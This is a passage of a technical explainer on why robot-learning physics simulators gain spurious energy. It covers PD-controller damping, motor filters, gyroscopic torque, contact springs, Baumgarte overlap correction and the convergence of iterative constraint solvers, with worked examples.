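Armature also makes the model more accurate for many machines. *OmniXtreme* (2026) lists armature values from 0.0036 to 0.025 kg m² for motors used in its work with a Unitree G1 humanoid. *When Robots Outweigh Objects* (2026) reports that the motors in a geared robot hand supply about three quarters of the finger joints' inertia. If the rotor supplied three quarters of the 0.01 kg m² inertia of the joint in the worked example, leaving the rotor out of the model would lower the start-of-step limit to 2.4 ms.

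*OmniXtreme* sets each motor's gains from its armature (the rotor's inertia), with a natural frequency of 10 Hz and twice the critical damping. If the simulator computed damping from the velocity at the start of each step and the rotor's inertia were the only inertia, the largest stable timestep would be 7.5 ms for every motor, because the gains scale with the inertia. With critical damping, it would be 13 ms. The inertia of the limbs adds some margin, but at a common 5 ms timestep the heavy damping restricts the simulation more than the stiffness does.

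Setting armature, the reflected inertia of the motors, higher than the hardware's makes the simulated robot more sluggish than the real one. In *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, increasing a simulated arm's armature without changing its weight made policies trained to copy demonstrations succeed less often, whatever the object's mass. A simulation may therefore be stable but still train the policy on a robot that moves differently from the real one.

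### Stable PD control

Animators ran into the servo problem before most robot-learning researchers did. To make simulated characters follow recorded human motion closely, they needed high gains, which required tiny timesteps (0.67 ms in one system). Tan, Liu and Turk (2011), in *Stable Proportional-Derivative Controllers*, later removed the need for such small timesteps by computing the torque from the state the joint will have at the end of the step.

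The program doesn't know that state yet, so the method estimates it. The next position is about q + hv, and the next velocity is v + ha, where a is the still unknown acceleration. Putting both into the PD rule and into Newton's law, and solving for a, gives

a = −[k(q + hv − q̄) + dv]/(I + hd)

where q̄ is now the target for the end of the step. The damping appears in the denominator, where it acts like extra inertia. For the forearm at 10 ms the denominator is 0.01 + 0.02, or three times the real inertia. More damping now also means more resistance to being accelerated, so a large d can't throw the joint backwards. For a whole robot, the same term turns the inertia matrix M into M + hD, where D contains the joints' damping values.

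Tan and colleagues' stability rule, d ≥ hk, allows time steps of up to 20 ms for the forearm. On a single joint, their method combined with explicit Euler is mathematically the same as semi-implicit Euler with end-of-step damping, if q + hv is taken as the position. Its exact limit is therefore 48 ms, so the rule is cautious. But the rule doesn't involve inertia, so it is safe for a single joint however light. With d = hk and a stiffness approaching infinity, the joint reaches its target in two steps. For robots with many joints, Tan and colleagues give an argument for stability but no full proof, and they report no instability in practice while the rule held.

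In a test on a pendulum with two motorised links, run at 60 steps per second with the damping d set to the stiffness k times the timestep h, ordinary and stable PD control were both stable at stiffnesses of 30 and 300. At 3,000 and 30,000, ordinary PD control diverged, while stable PD control followed the target with a largest error of about 0.017 rad at both joints. The error hardly changed between those two stiffnesses because the damper resisted all motion, including the intended motion, and so delayed the joint by about d/k, which is one timestep at either stiffness. At the target's top speed of 1 rad/s, a delay of 1/60 second gives an error of 0.0167 rad. Damping the joint towards the target's velocity instead of towards zero cut the first joint's error to 0.0001 rad at the highest stiffness.

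A toy mouse with a long tail of light links made ordinary PD control even harder to use. The simulation exploded when the stiffness was ten times the mass each joint supported. A stiffness 2,000 times lower was more stable, but the mouse missed the animator's poses. Stable PD control worked with a stiffness of 130 times the supported mass. In other scenes, characters kicked and caught balls at a timestep of 33 ms, 50 times longer than in the earlier system.

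The method requires the robot's inertia matrix and must solve a system of equations, which takes extra computation if the simulator doesn't expose its own solution. *Linear Time Stable PD Controllers for Physics-based Character Animation* reduces this computation to grow only in proportion to the number of joints, and the faster version improved the speed and quality of reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues' version is unsuitable for contact with the ground because a spring that works in both directions can pull a foot down.

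### Whether the engine knows about the damper

Many engines now include an end-of-step remedy, but it covers only forces the engine can identify as springs or dampers. MuJoCo's Euler integrator uses the matrix M + hD, where D contains only the damping declared on the joint. If the same damping is set as a motor gain instead, Euler computes its force from the velocity at the start of the step. The `implicitfast` integrator covers both kinds of damping, but neither integrator treats stiffness this way. A newer integrator, which MuJoCo's developers released in September 2026, also covers stiffness by adding h²K to the matrix, where K contains the stiffness values. With a 10 ms step, it gives the forearm an effective inertia of 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04 kg m².

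*ImpedanceMimic* uses the difference between joint and motor damping. One variant writes the policy's chosen damping into the joint before each control step, so MuJoCo's Euler integrator handles it implicitly. This removes the I/h cap on damping, but another bound on fixed gains remains.

In PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, the built-in joint drives use the position and velocity from the end of the step, which keeps them stable at any timestep but makes them inaccurate at large ones. *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a beam on a motorised joint that settled with much more damping in PhysX than in a Matlab model with the same gains. The results became comparable only at a timestep of 0.1 ms. An NVIDIA engineer suspected that the implicit drive was the cause. In the forearm example, such a drive has a decay factor of 0.5 per 10 ms step, while the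 exact motion has 0.37, so the joint approaches its target too slowly.

A program loses this protection if it computes motor torques itself and passes only the results to the engine, which then can't account for the torque falling as the joint slows. mujocolab's *Actuators*, a page of the mjlab documentation, therefore describes the built-in motors as the most stable option. A comment in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd* says implicit PD control is generally more accurate than explicit PD control at large timesteps. Researchers still compute torques outside the engine when they want a detailed motor model, such as a neural network fitted to measurements of real hardware, but the simulation may then need a shorter timestep.

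Stiff motors are also a problem for integrators that adjust their timestep automatically, because a high-gain controller forces them to take many tiny steps. Kurtz and Castro's integrator estimates how an outside controller's force would change during the step and treats that change implicitly. For a PD controller the estimate is exact, and the method becomes implicit Euler.

### Motor filters

Some models add a delay between the command and the motor's force. The usual form is a first-order filter, in which the motor's internal signal w approaches the command u at a rate set by a time constant T. In one Euler step the signal becomes

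w′ = w + h(u − w)/T

so the difference between signal and command is multiplied by 1 − h/T. If h is greater than T, the signal overshoots the command. If h is greater than 2T, each overshoot is larger than the last. With T = 4 ms, a 5 ms timestep overshoots by a quarter and then settles, but a 10 ms timestep multiplies the difference by −1.5 at each step, or by 58 in ten steps. The motor then applies growing forces in alternating directions even when the command is constant.

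According to MuJoCo's documentation, the filter starts to diverge when h > T, but by the documentation's own formula it overshoots without diverging when h is between T and 2T. The engine also offers an exact version that multiplies the difference by e^(−h/T), which is always between 0 and 1, so the signal never overshoots.

### Fast spins

A spinning body can gain energy in a similar way with no motor, spring or contact. If its three main moments of inertia differ, as in a brick or a flattened egg, it can tumble while no outside torque acts on it. Its angular momentum stays constant, but its angular velocity Ω keeps changing direction. Engines represent this with a gyroscopic torque:

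I Ω̇ = −Ω × IΩ

Here I is a matrix that holds the body's moments of inertia, and Ω̇ is the angular acceleration. The gyroscopic torque is always perpendicular to Ω, so it does no work in reality. If the program computes it at the start of a step and holds it for the whole step, the body turns away from that direction while the torque stays fixed. Writing g for Ω × IΩ, the kinetic energy changes by

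ΔE = ½h² gᵀI⁻¹g

which is never negative. Semi-implicit Euler doesn't prevent this gain, because it uses the new velocity only to update the orientation.

The torque grows with the square of the spin, as Catto points out, so the percentage of energy gained per step also increases as the body speeds up. An ellipsoid with semi-axes of 15, 10 and 7 cm, spinning at 20 rad/s with equal components about its three axes, gains 0.32% in energy in one 10 ms step. At 40 rad/s it gains 1.3%.

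Many game engines avoid the problem by dropping the gyroscopic torque. Catto did this for years, until a creature's staff in *Diablo 3* spun too much and a test capsule never stopped spinning. Catto's new method evaluates the torque at the end of the step and corrects its initial guess once. The capsule then behaves plausibly and a tumbling object moves properly, but the object slowly loses kinetic energy. In the default setting of ODE, a robotics and games engine, rotating bodies with unequal moments of inertia also gained energy. A patch on SourceForge fixed this, again by computing the torque implicitly.

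MuJoCo's example model simulates an ellipsoid of the dimensions above rolling down a slope of about 27 degrees, with a timestep of 10 ms. Gravity makes the ellipsoid spin faster as it descends. This energy gain is physically correct, but the faster spin increases the gyroscopic error. The simulation quickly diverges with the Euler integrator, while the `implicit` and `implicitfast` integrators both handle it well.

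The `implicitfast` integrator leaves out the derivatives of gyroscopic forces to save computation, and MuJoCo's developers needed several attempts to repair it for such bodies. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April they added the implicit midpoint rule for bodies that have no joints. The rule conserved these bodies' kinetic energy to the precision of the computer's arithmetic as long as no outside torque acted. But it held outside forces constant during each step, and bodies gained energy when they touched something or moved through a fluid. The developers restricted the rule in May and replaced it in July. The engine now solves a small, separate set of equations for each free body that includes the missing derivatives.

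Spinning free bodies no longer gain energy, even with contacts or in a fluid. The new method damps tumbling slightly, at a rate per step that grows with (h|Ω|)², so the developers recommend RK4 for bodies that must tumble for a long time without losing energy. For links connected by joints, `implicitfast` still omits the derivatives, so a robot with fast-rotating limbs may need the slower `implicit` integrator.

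## How do contacts and overlap correction launch bodies?

The ground pushes on a robot's foot only while the two touch. The simulator checks for contacts once per timestep, so by the time it detects one, the foot is usually already inside the ground. Some engines treat the overlap as a compressed spring, but most current robot simulators treat it as a violated constraint and add a correction that pushes the bodies apart. Either method can leave a body with more energy than it had before the contact.

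### A contact spring that acts only at whole steps

Suppose a 1 kg ball hits a floor modelled as an undamped spring with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m. The spring pushes only while the ball overlaps the floor. A real spring of this kind would send the ball back at its arrival speed. The simulator uses semi-implicit Euler with a time step of h = 0.01 s. The ball arrives at 1 m/s, or 1 cm per step, and the calculation ignores gravity during the contact.

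In each step, the spring changes the ball's velocity by hk/m times the overlap, which is 0.5 m/s per centimetre of overlap. The ball then moves 1 cm for every 1 m/s of its new velocity.

Suppose the ball is just touching the floor when the simulator first checks. With no overlap there is no force, so the ball travels a full centimetre into the floor. In the next step, that overlap slows the ball by 0.5 m/s, and it sinks another 0.5 cm. The 1.5 cm overlap then changes its velocity by 0.75 m/s upward, which turns the ball around. Two steps later it leaves at 1.0625 m/s, with 12.9% more kinetic energy than it had when it arrived.

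If the ball is instead 0.35 cm deep at the first check, or 35% of the distance it travels in one step, the spring slows it immediately. The ball then leaves at 0.942 m/s, with 11.2% less energy. In the table, positive velocities point into the floor.

| Step | Bare touch: velocity (m/s) | Bare touch: overlap (cm) | 35% overlap: velocity (m/s) | 35% overlap: overlap (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 |
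| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 1.175 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.238 | 1.413 |
| 3 | −0.250 | 1.250 | −0.469 | 0.944 |
| 4 | −0.875 | 0.375 | −0.941 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −1.063 | clear | −0.942 | clear |

The two balls differ because the simulator samples the spring force only four or five times during the contact. A real spring would change the velocity by exactly 2 m/s. The sampled overlaps add up to 4.125 cm in the first case and 3.884 cm in the second, so the velocity changes by 2.063 and 1.942 m/s. A 3% error in the total push causes a 6% error in the exit speed and an error of about 12% in the energy. These percentages are the same for any arrival speed.

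These two cases are close to the extremes. The ball gains energy if its first overlap is less than 18% or more than 67% of the distance it travels in one step, and loses energy in between.

We can also calculate the error from Q, the quantity that semi-implicit Euler conserves on a spring. Before contact, v² is constant, and during contact Q is constant. When the simulator first detects an overlap x, Q is smaller than v² by ω²x(hv − x). This difference is zero if the ball is just touching the surface and largest if x is half the distance the ball travels in a step, when it equals (hω)²/4 of v², or 12.5% here. The ball regains a similar amount as it leaves, depending on the size of the last overlap, and it gains energy overall if it regains more than it lost on entering. A 1 ms timestep reduces the maximum difference to 0.125%, so shortening the timestep is an effective way to reduce this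 error.

The error is much larger for light bodies. If the ball weighs 100 g instead of 1 kg, hω rises from 0.71 to 2.24, which is past the stability limit of 2. If the ball is barely touching the surface when a step begins, it again sinks 1 cm, where the spring pushes with 50 N. Over 10 ms, that force changes the ball's velocity by 5 m/s, so a ball that arrived at 1 m/s leaves at 4 m/s, with sixteen times its original energy. With explicit Euler, even the 1 kg ball would leave such a contact with more than eight times its original energy.

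Designers of force-feedback devices have the same problem when a person presses a motorised handle against a simulated wall. *Analysis of Contact Instability in the Virtual Wall*, a thesis chapter, points out that the wall's spring can switch on up to one sampling period late. By then the spring holds potential energy, although the hand has done no work to compress it. Switching off late removes energy. These energy changes have the opposite signs to those in the ball example because the chapter treats the force between samples differently.

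The chapter doesn't prove that the gains and losses cancel over many contacts, and it tentatively infers from similar systems that the net gain has no upper bound. For the 1 kg ball, the gain averages 0.5% per bounce over all possible timings. A controller that can choose when to touch the ground can gain more than this average.

Adding a damper to the contact spring removes energy, but a damping force computed from the velocity at the start of the step has the same stability problem as a servo's damper. MuJoCo's developers also object that the force in a spring-damper contact depends only on position and velocity, so it ignores other forces on the body. If a motor presses a foot down harder, the floor doesn't push back harder until the foot has sunk further. The simulator therefore makes a new error at every step while correcting the last one, which causes instability.

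### Baumgarte stabilisation

A constraint solver takes the other forces into account and computes an impulse to stop two touching bodies from moving further into each other. This condition applies only to velocity, so a foot resting motionless 1 cm below the ground satisfies it and would stay there without a correction.

Some overlap between bodies is unavoidable when a simulator checks for collisions only at separate moments. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) explains that the depth of the overlap depends on the timestep and the bodies' speed, and that integration errors and imprecise solvers add to it. According to *Contact Models in Robotics*, a simulator could remove the overlap by moving the bodies back to a valid position, but the repeated collision detection would take too much computation for most robotics work.

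The usual alternative is Baumgarte stabilisation, which converts the overlap into a velocity. If p is the depth of the overlap, the solver requires the bodies to separate at a speed of at least

v = βp/h

The number β is the error reduction parameter (ERP). At β = 0 there is no correction, and at β = 1 the bodies separate fast enough to remove the whole overlap in one timestep. At β = 0.2, each step removes a fifth of the remaining overlap, so about 11% is left after ten steps.

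The method is simple and still common. In a comparison of eight solvers by Box2D (2024), Catto's two-dimensional game engine, the sample code adds the correction by changing one line and uses β = 0.2. Havok (2026) describes the position correction in its current game engine as consistent with Baumgarte stabilisation.

PhysX applies the same idea to the constraints that make up its joints. According to NVIDIA's *1d Constraint Formulation* (2024), users can't change the multiplier, which is 1 in the engine's older solver. The newer solver divides the timestep among its position iterations. Removing the whole error in one of these short intervals would require a very high temporary velocity, so the solver uses a multiplier of 1/√n, where n is the number of position iterations. According to the same document, a larger multiplier risks adding energy because the corrected velocity overshoots the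 value that would be right without the error.

Overlap correction can give a body a large velocity. Suppose a body starts 10 cm deep in the floor of a simulation that runs at 60 Hz. With β = 1, the solver tries to correct the whole overlap in one step of 1/60 second, so it gives the body an upward speed of 6 m/s, enough to rise 1.8 m. A 1 kg body receives 18 J of kinetic energy, although lifting it 10 cm to the surface would have taken only about 1 J. If the engine caps the separating speed at 1 m/s, the body can rise only 5 cm on one push and needs several steps to get out.

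A shorter timestep makes these launches worse. At 200 Hz, the same overlap and β give 20 m/s, enough to rise 20 m. The correction speed is proportional to 1/h, so the energy is proportional to 1/h². A value of β that is safe at one timestep can therefore launch bodies at another. With β = 0.2 at 60 Hz, the first push gives the body 1.2 m/s, and gravity would stop it after 7 cm, before it clears the floor. At 200 Hz, the first push gives it 4 m/s, and it could rise 80 cm.

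### Why the velocity outlasts the overlap

The correction speed does harm mainly because it lasts beyond one step. Baumgarte stabilisation adds it to the body's real velocity, which the simulator carries into the next step. By then the overlap is gone and the required separating speed is zero. The body is already moving away faster than that, so the constraint is satisfied. A contact can only push, so only gravity or another collision will slow the body down.

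A joint is less likely to launch its bodies this way because it can both push and pull. Once the gap in the joint has closed, the solver removes the correction speed in the next step by requiring a relative velocity of zero. Joints can still oscillate. In the pendulum simulations in *Rigid-Body Simulation with Gaming Engines* (de Jong, 2014), Baumgarte stabilisation made the mass bounce at the end of its rigid link as if on a spring, though the error didn't grow. That test used β = 0.2 and a very long timestep of 0.1 s. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* warns that correcting the whole error in one step can cause excessive oscillation.

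A simulator can avoid the leftover velocity by stopping the approach and removing the overlap separately. One set of impulses changes the bodies' real velocities to stop the approach. Another set produces temporary "pseudo velocities", which the engine uses only to move the bodies apart and then discards. This method is often called split impulse. In the 60 Hz example, the body moves up 10 cm and is left with no upward velocity.

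Catto added position-only correction to Box2D in 2007. Objects that started out overlapping then separated gently instead of flying apart. The correction doesn't change kinetic energy, but it can add potential energy by lifting a body, as it added the 1 J in the example above. Catto remarks that the only way to avoid this would be to shrink objects when they overlap.

Position-only correction takes more computation. In Box2D's comparison, with four velocity iterations and two position iterations, it raised passes over the constraints from six to eight per step. De Jong notes that it can also perform poorly on large errors, because it assumes that the constraint changes in proportion to the movement. Limiting each correction and repeating it helps, but takes still more computation. In the pendulum test, position-only correction kept the link's length most accurately but lost a lot of energy,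 so the pendulum rose less with every swing.

Box2D's comparison also includes a method called relaxation. The solver first computes velocities that include the overlap correction, and the engine uses them to move the bodies. The solver then solves the constraints again without the correction, updating the velocities but not the positions. In the 60 Hz example, the body moves at 6 m/s for one step, and the second solve removes that velocity.

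The second solve can do this even though contacts can't pull, because the solver limits the total impulse over the step, not each change to it, so it can undo a push it applied earlier in the same step. Catto says that relaxation takes a lot of computation but improves the simulation dramatically.

### An elastic ball that gains height at any timestep

Baumgarte stabilisation can also add energy in ordinary bounces. Simulators usually describe a bounce with a coefficient of restitution, e, which is the ratio of separating speed to approach speed. In the formulation described in *Contact Models in Robotics*, the solver adds the overlap correction to the bounce speed, so a perfectly elastic ball (e = 1) that overlaps the surface it hits can leave faster than it arrived.

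Suppose a ball arrives at speed u and the simulator first finds it at a depth of s times one step's travel, where s is between 0 and 1. The overlap is shu. Dividing by h cancels the timestep, so the required exit speed is

v = eu + βsu

With e = 1 and β = 0.2, the ball leaves at up to 1.2 times its arrival speed, with up to 44% more energy. Averaged over all values of s, the energy gain is 21% per bounce. A shorter timestep h makes the overlap shallower, but the correction divides the overlap by h, so the gain stays the same.

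De Jong observed this in simulations of an elastic sphere with timesteps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 s. The extra energy persisted at the shorter timesteps with Baumgarte stabilisation, whereas the motion approached the exact solution with position-only correction. The version of Bullet then built into the 3D program Blender appeared to use position-only correction for deep overlaps and Baumgarte for shallow ones. The sphere gained energy there too, by amounts that varied almost randomly with the timestep.

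### How deep overlaps arise

Fast motion is the simplest cause of overlap. A foot that swings down at 5 m/s can be 2.5 cm inside the ground before a simulator with a 5 ms timestep finds the contact. The correction speed for overlap from one step's travel can't exceed β times the arrival speed. If the foot should have stopped on impact and β is 0.2, it leaves with at most 4% of the kinetic energy it brought. Even at β = 1, it can't leave faster than it arrived. Overlaps that don't come from fast motion are more dangerous, because their depth isn't limited by the energy the body already had.

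Training programs often reset robots to random poses, and on uneven ground a reset can place the feet below the surface. If the 12 kg four-legged robot from the first example starts with its feet 5 cm deep, a 5 ms timestep and β = 0.2 give a correction speed of 2 m/s. If the legs are stiff enough to move the whole body at that speed, the robot begins the attempt with 24 J of kinetic energy that its motors didn't supply.

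**Self-collision.** Engines often represent links with simple boxes and capsules, and the shapes of two neighbouring links can overlap at their joint in every pose. If the engine checks that pair for collisions, the contact correction pushes the links apart while the joint holds them together, and the solver applies opposing impulses at every step because no movement can satisfy both constraints. Most engines can ignore collisions between a link and its parent, but a policy can still drive a foot into the robot's trunk, which isn't the foot's parent link. Strong motors can keep pressing the two shapes into each other, and when the motors stop pushing, the correction throws them apart.

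**Joint limits** work like contacts, with an angle in place of a depth. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* uses the same correction for both, with a separate β for each. A joint turning at 20 rad/s can overshoot its limit by 0.1 rad in one 5 ms step. With β = 1, the correction sends it back at 20 rad/s. If the policy has set a target beyond the limit, the motor drives the joint into the stop again, and the limb may rattle. Unlike the motor's work, the energy that the correction adds has no physical source. If the solver stops too early, a strong motor can also push the joint steadily further past its limit.

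### Why a benchmark switched the correction off

Researchers at RSL, the ETH Zurich laboratory that developed the simulator RaiSim, compared it with Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo and DART in a set of tests called SimBenchmark. In most tests, they turned off error correction in RaiSim, Bullet and ODE by setting the error reduction parameter to zero. They explained that the correction isn't based on physics, can produce unrealistic motion, and adds artificial forces, so the simulated system no longer conserves energy or momentum. They also wanted to measure the accuracy of the constraint solver itself, which would have been obscured by correcting its results.

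This was a sensible choice for a comparison, but it isn't a general recommendation. The researchers also report that a nonzero value significantly reduces overlap. Without correction, small errors can accumulate over a long simulation until feet sink into the ground or, in engines that store each link's position separately, joints drift apart.

### Restitution and friction

Restitution can add energy even when the simulator has no overlap to correct and solves its equations exactly. The fault then lies in the collision law, because Newton's law of restitution sets how fast the bodies must separate without limiting how much energy that takes. This can happen when contacts have friction. *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts Part I* (Glocker, 2012) proves that kinetic energy can't rise in a system with only joints and frictionless contacts if the coefficient of restitution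 e is between 0 and 1.

In Glocker's simplest example, one mass moves towards a wall at speed v, and an equal mass is at rest behind the first. A one-way clutch lets the masses move apart but not closer together. The wall is perfectly elastic, so the law requires the first mass to rebound at v. Because the clutch prevents it from approaching the second mass, the second mass must also move away from the wall at v. The kinetic energy doubles from ½mv² to mv². The wall delivers an impulse of 3mv, compared with 2mv if the first mass had hit it alone.

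Friction can act like this clutch when it stops a sliding contact point. Glocker analyses an example first reported by Kane, in which the tip of a double pendulum strikes a rough surface. With a coefficient of restitution e = 0.5 and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the kinetic energy rises from 0.278 to 0.442 J. With e = 0.7, it rises to 0.767 J.

The pendulum gains energy because, in that pose, the friction that stops the tip from sliding also drives it into the surface. At e = 0.5, the tip must still rebound at half its approach speed, so the surface has to push harder. Glocker's figures give an upward impulse of 3.41 N s and an energy gain of 0.16 J. Without friction, an impulse of 1.20 N s would be enough, and the pendulum would lose 0.08 J.

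An alternative, Poisson's law, sets the ratio between the compression and rebound impulses in a collision. *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* (2021) notes that this law can also predict an increase in kinetic energy. Glocker (2013) warns that any nonzero restitution at a contact with friction may cause such an increase.

These collision equations don't include the timestep, so neither a smaller timestep nor a more accurate solver removes the extra energy. Setting restitution to zero removes it. Glocker proves that a completely inelastic impact never increases kinetic energy, whatever combination of contacts, joints and friction the system contains.

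## What happens when the constraint solver stops too early?

Overlap correction and bouncing can add energy even when the solver finds the exact impulses that satisfy its equations. Many solvers stop before finding them, after a fixed number of iterations, so the bodies move with whatever error remains. Games typically use 4 to 8 iterations, according to Box2D. By default, PhysX uses four iterations that correct positions and velocities and one that corrects only velocities, according to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*.

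### Projected Gauss-Seidel

The usual method of this kind is projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS). The solver takes the constraints one at a time, computes the impulse that would satisfy that constraint alone, and immediately applies it to the two bodies. "Projected" means the solver limits each impulse to physically possible values, so a contact, for example, never pulls. The new velocities usually violate neighbouring constraints, so the solver goes through all the constraints again. Each pass is called an iteration, or sweep.

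Suppose a 10 kg block rests on a 1 kg block, which rests on the floor. Before the solve, gravity has given both blocks a downward speed of 0.1 m/s, about what it adds in 10 ms. The solver starts at the floor contact, where it applies an impulse of 0.1 N s to stop the light block. The heavy block is still falling at 0.1 m/s, so the solver then makes the two speeds equal at the contact between the blocks. The heavy block's momentum is now shared across 11 kg, so both blocks fall at 0.091 m/s and violate the floor contact again.

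Each sweep leaves 10/11 of the error. After four sweeps the blocks still have 68% of their original speed, and it takes 49 sweeps to get below 1%. The floor should supply a total impulse of 1.1 N s, but after four sweeps it has supplied 0.35 N s. With the heavier block on the bottom, each sweep leaves 1/11 of the error. In general, the fraction left is the top block's mass divided by the total mass.

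| Top block | Bottom block | Left after 4 sweeps | Sweeps to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 10 kg | 0.007% | 2 |
| 1 kg | 1 kg | 6% | 7 |
| 10 kg | 1 kg | 68% | 49 |
| 100 kg | 1 kg | 96% | 463 |
| 1,000 kg | 1 kg | 99.6% | 4,608 |

The order in which the solver visits the contacts determines where the error ends up. If it visited the contact between the blocks first and the floor contact last, the light block would be at rest after four sweeps, but the heavy block would be sinking into it at 0.075 m/s. Havok deliberately solves ground contacts last so that they override less important constraints.

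### How leftover speed becomes a false push

After four sweeps, the two blocks are still falling at 0.068 m/s, so in a 10 ms timestep they sink 0.7 mm into the floor. In the next step, gravity adds another 0.1 m/s, and the solver again removes only part of their downward speed. If nothing corrected the overlap, the blocks would soon sink at a steady 0.22 m/s.

Baumgarte correction with β = 0.2 stops the sinking only once the blocks are 1.1 cm deep. At that depth, the correction sets a target upward speed of 0.22 m/s at every step, but the solver's four sweeps produce only enough upward impulse to cancel gravity, so the blocks appear to be at rest.

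If a robot now lifts the heavy block away, the light block has only one contact left. PGS solves a single contact exactly in one visit, so the light block gets the full 0.22 m/s, although nothing has pushed it. This speed grows with the mass ratio. Under a 100 kg block, the light block would settle 12 cm deep and leave at 2.5 m/s, enough to rise 31 cm, unless the engine capped the speed.

Researchers rarely record the overlaps between objects that remain when the solver stops too early. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands. The papers that report how far a hand sinks into an object do not measure that depth in the physics simulation that produced the motion.

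### Warm starting

A solver can need fewer sweeps if it starts from the previous timestep's impulses instead of from zero. This is called warm starting, and it works well for bodies at rest because the forces on them hardly change, so the solver can converge over several timesteps.

In the two-block example, warm starting stops the sinking even without overlap correction. With four sweeps per step, the blocks sink 3 mm in the first five steps. By then the stored impulses have grown too large, because they stopped the leftover motion as well as cancelling gravity. The blocks therefore rise at up to 0.03 m/s and settle about 2 mm deep. This upward motion is a numerical error, but it is small and soon dies out.

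Reusing old impulses is riskier when the contacts change. Suppose the heavy block disappears between two steps. The floor contact still has its stored impulse of 1.1 N s, which would now send the 1 kg light block upward at 1 m/s. The solver can remove the excess in the same step if, as in relaxation, it limits the total impulse rather than each change. Catto calls this crucial for avoiding jitter. In a large pile, a few sweeps may remove only part of the excess.

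Warm starting also doesn't help in the first step after a training program resets a robot, unless the program supplies suitable impulses.

### What makes a solve slow

The two contacts affect each other through the light block. Solvers describe such effects with the Delassus matrix, which Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, define as the matrix that converts impulses at the contacts into velocity changes there. For the two blocks it is

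G = [1, −1; −1, 1.1]

The diagonal entries give each impulse's effect on its own contact, and the off-diagonal entries give its effect on the other contact. Each PGS sweep leaves (−1)²/(1 × 1.1) = 10/11 of the error. PGS converges quickly when the diagonal entries dominate and slowly when correcting one contact disturbs a neighbour almost as much as it helps. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *CRISP* that solvers of this type, which ODE, Bullet, DART and Isaac Sim use, are not guaranteed to converge when many contacts are tightly coupled.

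The solver converges slowly on long chains, even if all the bodies weigh the same, because corrections have to pass from one body to the next. In a stack of N equal blocks, the slowest part of the error is multiplied by cos²(π/2N) on each sweep. Reducing it to 1% of its initial size takes about 190 sweeps for ten blocks and about 750 for twenty.

High mass ratios along a chain combine both problems. *Projective Affine Body Dynamics for Multibody Systems* (2026) reports that a simulated stack of six boxes, each ten times as heavy as the one below, was unstable with the PhysX solver that handles one contact at a time.

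A robot's own joints don't have to cause this problem. *Contact Models in Robotics* explains that early versions of ODE and Bullet stored each link separately and used constraints to enforce the joints. Engines such as MuJoCo and DART store joint angles instead, which builds ordinary joints into the equations of motion and leaves the solver fewer constraints.

Closed loops, such as the two four-bar linkages in each leg of the two-legged robot Cassie, still need extra constraints in those engines. A correction at one joint can travel around the loop and disturb that joint again. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* states that simulations can become unstable when users close a loop with one of PhysX's general-purpose joints. It lists high motor gains as a typical cause, because they make stiff constraints conflict.

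When hard constraints conflict, the solver has no solution to converge to. For example, a 1 kg body might be stuck between the floor and a fixed plate, in a gap 4 mm too small for it. The floor contact requires the body to move up, and the plate contact requires it to move down. With β = 0.2 and a 10 ms timestep, the two required velocities differ by 0.08 m/s, so each sweep adds about 0.08 N s to both impulses. With warm starting and four sweeps per step, each impulse reaches about 3.2 N s after ten steps, equivalent to squeezing the body with 320 N. More sweeps per step make the impulses grow faster. The friction limit depends on the contact force, so it rises too, and the body may stick in place.

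### Substeps instead of iterations

Temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS) uses the same sweeps but moves the bodies after each one, so the next sweep starts from updated positions. In PhysX, it divides the timestep into as many substeps as there are position iterations and visits every constraint once per substep. Catto considers the name misleading because the change is in the timestep, not in the Gauss-Seidel method. The engine keeps the amount of computation manageable by not repeating the collision search in each substep. It stores each contact point's place on both bodies and recalculates only the distance between those two places. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* lists TGS as the default and recommends it for jointed robots.

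With β = 0.2 and no warm starting, four substeps of one sweep each reduce the two blocks' resting overlap from 11 mm to 3 mm. But the solver's target upward speed for the blocks rises slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25 m/s, because each correction has only a quarter of the time. PhysX can remove this speed with velocity iterations, which, like Box2D's relaxation, leave out the overlap correction. These figures assume that gravity acts evenly across the substeps, which is an option in PhysX but not the default.

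The evidence for substeps comes largely from *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019), which compared one large step of n iterations with n substeps of one iteration each. The tests used a related solver that corrects positions and then derives velocities from them. Macklin and colleagues argue that the position error caused by gravity and other outside forces in one step is proportional to the square of the step size, so shorter steps reduce it quickly.

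The hardest test was a hanging chain of 20 particles of 1 kg each, spaced 1 cm apart, with a weight at the bottom that brought the mass ratio to 1:100,000. The largest position error was 322.1 m with 100 iterations and 3.2 m with 100 substeps. Even the smaller error is far too large for a chain that should have been only about 20 cm long.

More moderate cases worked well. Macklin and colleagues hung a weight from a chain of rigid bodies at a mass ratio of 1:1,000:

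| Substeps × iterations | Computing time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 4 ms | joints visibly separate |
| 1 × 500 | 17 ms | chain still stretches |
| 100 × 1 | 6 ms | stiff and stable |

In another test, a heavy box rested on a stack of capsules. The stack quickly collapsed with 100 solver iterations but stayed up with 100 substeps, although the program checked for collisions only once per frame in both cases.

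In all of these problems, 100 iterations came nowhere near a solution. Substeps lose their advantage when iterations can solve the problem. For the 10 kg block on the 1 kg block, substeps leave less overlap than iterations up to about 60 sweeps per step, and more beyond that. Very short substeps also cause rounding error, because adding a tiny movement to a large coordinate may not change the stored number.

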